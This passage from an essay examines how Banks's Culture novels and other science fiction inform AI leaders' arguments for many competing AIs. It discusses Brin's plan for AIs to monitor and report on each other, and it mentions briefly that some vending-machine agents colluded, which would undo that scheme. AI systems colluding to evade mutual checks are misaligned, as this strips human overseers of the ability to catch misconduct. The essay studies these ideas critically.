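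A statistical tendency of this kind depends on many people deciding separately. Suppose each person has a 51 per cent chance of choosing decently. If 10,001 people decide independently, the chance that most of them choose decently is about 98 per cent. If only 25 people decide, it is 54 per cent. The argument is therefore much weaker if AI leaves the important decisions to a few companies, governments or machines, and it depends more on the number of independent powers than Amodei says. He does warn that the struggle against authoritarian governments will be long and that "victory is not assured".

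The novel also supports him less than his summary suggests, because the hero doesn't win by his values alone. A drone blackmails the hero into going, a ship trains him on the way, and the Culture's secret service uses him to bring down the empire. Boucher and McAvan stress that the emperor dies when a disguised Culture drone reflects a shot back. A reader could at least as reasonably conclude that the side with the cleverer machines wins. Banks also decided the result, and he wanted the Culture to win.

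Amodei imagines an economy of many AIs in a different part of the essay, without mentioning Banks. He suggests that AI systems might run a capitalist economy among themselves and give people a share of the enormous proceeds, based on what the AIs think it makes sense to reward. Their judgement would ultimately derive from human values. This is closer to a kindly version of *Accelerando* than to the Culture, which has no money. He adds that the economy might instead run on "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency from a novel by Cory Doctorow. In a footnote he suspects that something as complex as an economy needs mostly decentralised management, though he reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's objection that firms like Walmart may now know enough about their customers that Hayek's case for decentralisation needs revising. Amodei admires the Culture's values but doubts the central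 planning that Banks defended.

*Machina Deus*, a critical post on the blog Continuations, argues that Amodei's essay reveals a deep longing to submit to gods, and cites the essay's ending as evidence. Its other evidence includes an answer from Anthropic's own model, Claude, which named Jesus Christ when asked whom it associates with the words "loving grace". But the essay's title comes from a poem by Richard Brautigan, and Amodei expects people to go on arguing about how to organise society, which seems inconsistent with a longing to submit.

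### The case for many AIs, with and without Banks

The people who have argued most directly for many AIs mostly did so without referring to the Culture novels. When Musk, Altman and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, their announcement said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and that as many people as possible should have it. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that humanity restrains a Dr. Evil, the villain of the *Austin Powers* films, because most people are good and can act together. He expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad one in the same way, and thought this was safer than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

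Scott Alexander objected on Slate Star Codex that this assumes a slow takeoff, and that in a fast one, sharing the research may only help careless people build a superintelligent AI first. He also thought Altman was worrying about the wrong problem, since nobody yet knew how to make such an AI obey Dr. Evil or anyone else.

OpenAI's founders were also thinking about a rival, Hassabis. In a September 2017 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that Musk feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said he was worried that Musk might end up with the same kind of control. Hassabis and Musk both admired the Culture, but Musk still didn't trust Hassabis to control an AI like its Minds. The founders were also less committed to sharing than they seemed. Sutskever had written in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI,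 and Musk had agreed.

The novelist David Brin made a more detailed proposal in *Wired* in 2023. He would give each AI a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, so that others could refuse to deal with any AI without one. A registered AI would have a reputation to lose, and Brin would also reward AIs for reporting each other's misdeeds. He compared this to hiring a lawyer when someone else's clever lawyer attacks you. His plan resembles the way suspicious Minds expose the plotters in *Excession*, but he based his argument on courts, markets and science, where rivals already catch each other's mistakes. The plan fails if the AIs prefer to collude, as some of the vending-machine agents did, so the reward for informing has to be worth more to them than what they would gain by colluding.

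The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, used Banks's novels as a warning. For his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023), he asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, and the Culture was by far the most common answer. But he found that the Minds made all the important decisions and that the human heroes were mostly their pawns. He quoted an essay against the Culture by Gavin Leech, who also wrote the report on Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein's predictions. Buterin concluded that people in a friendly world dominated by superintelligent AI would find it very hard to be anything but pets.

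Having many Minds doesn't solve this problem, because they can check each other without consulting anyone else. Buterin proposed that people gradually merge with their machines, starting with brain-computer links. Musk had reached much the same conclusion seven years earlier.

### Cautionary tales and road maps

Stross wrote in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction* (Scientific American, December 2023) that technology billionaires had mistaken cautionary tales for plans to follow, and that the rest of us were stuck going along with them. He repeated a well-known joke about a company that proudly builds the Torment Nexus from the novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

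The charge of mistaking a warning for a promise doesn't fit the Culture very well. Stross himself calls it a "galactic socialist utopia" and finds it ironic that Musk named his barges after its ships. Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, points out that the Culture really is the utopia Musk says he is building. Walter thinks Musk has missed something else, and blames Musk's class as well as his money.

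Banks would probably have agreed that his rich admirers had missed something. He was an outspoken socialist who, according to The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025), could never understand why right-wing fans liked his novels. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* defends Musk and Jeff Bezos, another fan, but quotes Banks's remark that he pretty much despised American libertarianism. A reader can want the Culture's abundance and believe, against Banks, that private companies will produce it. Private ownership of the machines is harder to reconcile with the novels, in which nobody owns a Mind. An AI company owns its models and can copy, edit or delete them, which makes it more like Rajaniemi's Founders.

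These leaders may also have cited novels to explain views they already held. Amodei's reasons for expecting decent values to spread do not depend on Banks. In a footnote he apologises for bringing in science fiction, though he calls it one of our only sources of "expansive thought experiments about the future". His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, instead uses a scene from the film *Contact* in which a scientist says she would ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. Banks is more likely to have influenced Hassabis, who read him long before founding a company, though Hassabis told the Stanford audience that his ambitions also came from chess and from biographies of Alan Turing and Richard Feynman.

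Boucher and McAvan argue that Banks gives Silicon Valley's leaders a respectable, ready-made picture of the future, which helps to justify the disruption AI causes now. They don't think these leaders are trying to turn the novels into fact. They emphasize Special Circumstances, the secret service that does shameful things for good ends, and compare it to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's *state of exception*, in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to deal with an emergency. If leaders believe that a society like the Culture is coming, mass unemployment or contempt for democracy may seem acceptable for the sake of reaching it.

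This is a plausible account of how a utopia can be misused, but the evidence is thin. None of the remarks they quote from the leaders mentions Special Circumstances. They infer from the name of Musk's family office that he sees himself as the Excession, a superior intellect manipulating everyone else, but he may just have liked the book. They also say Amodei called the Culture's values a winning strategy because the Culture uses AI to bypass competition and violence. His actual reason was that such values draw people together, and that AI only speeds up the process.

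Asking people directly is a better method, and Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard did this for *What AI Researchers Read*. They interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK and identified six roles that literature played for them. Such interviews can show that a kind of influence exists, but twenty people are too few to show how common it is. If one researcher in ten had chosen a project because of a novel, even a random sample of twenty would have about a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of including none of them. People also tend to remember a book they loved more easily than a grant that was available at the time. Most researchers also don't decide whether their company will share its models, race its rivals or join them in a single laboratory.
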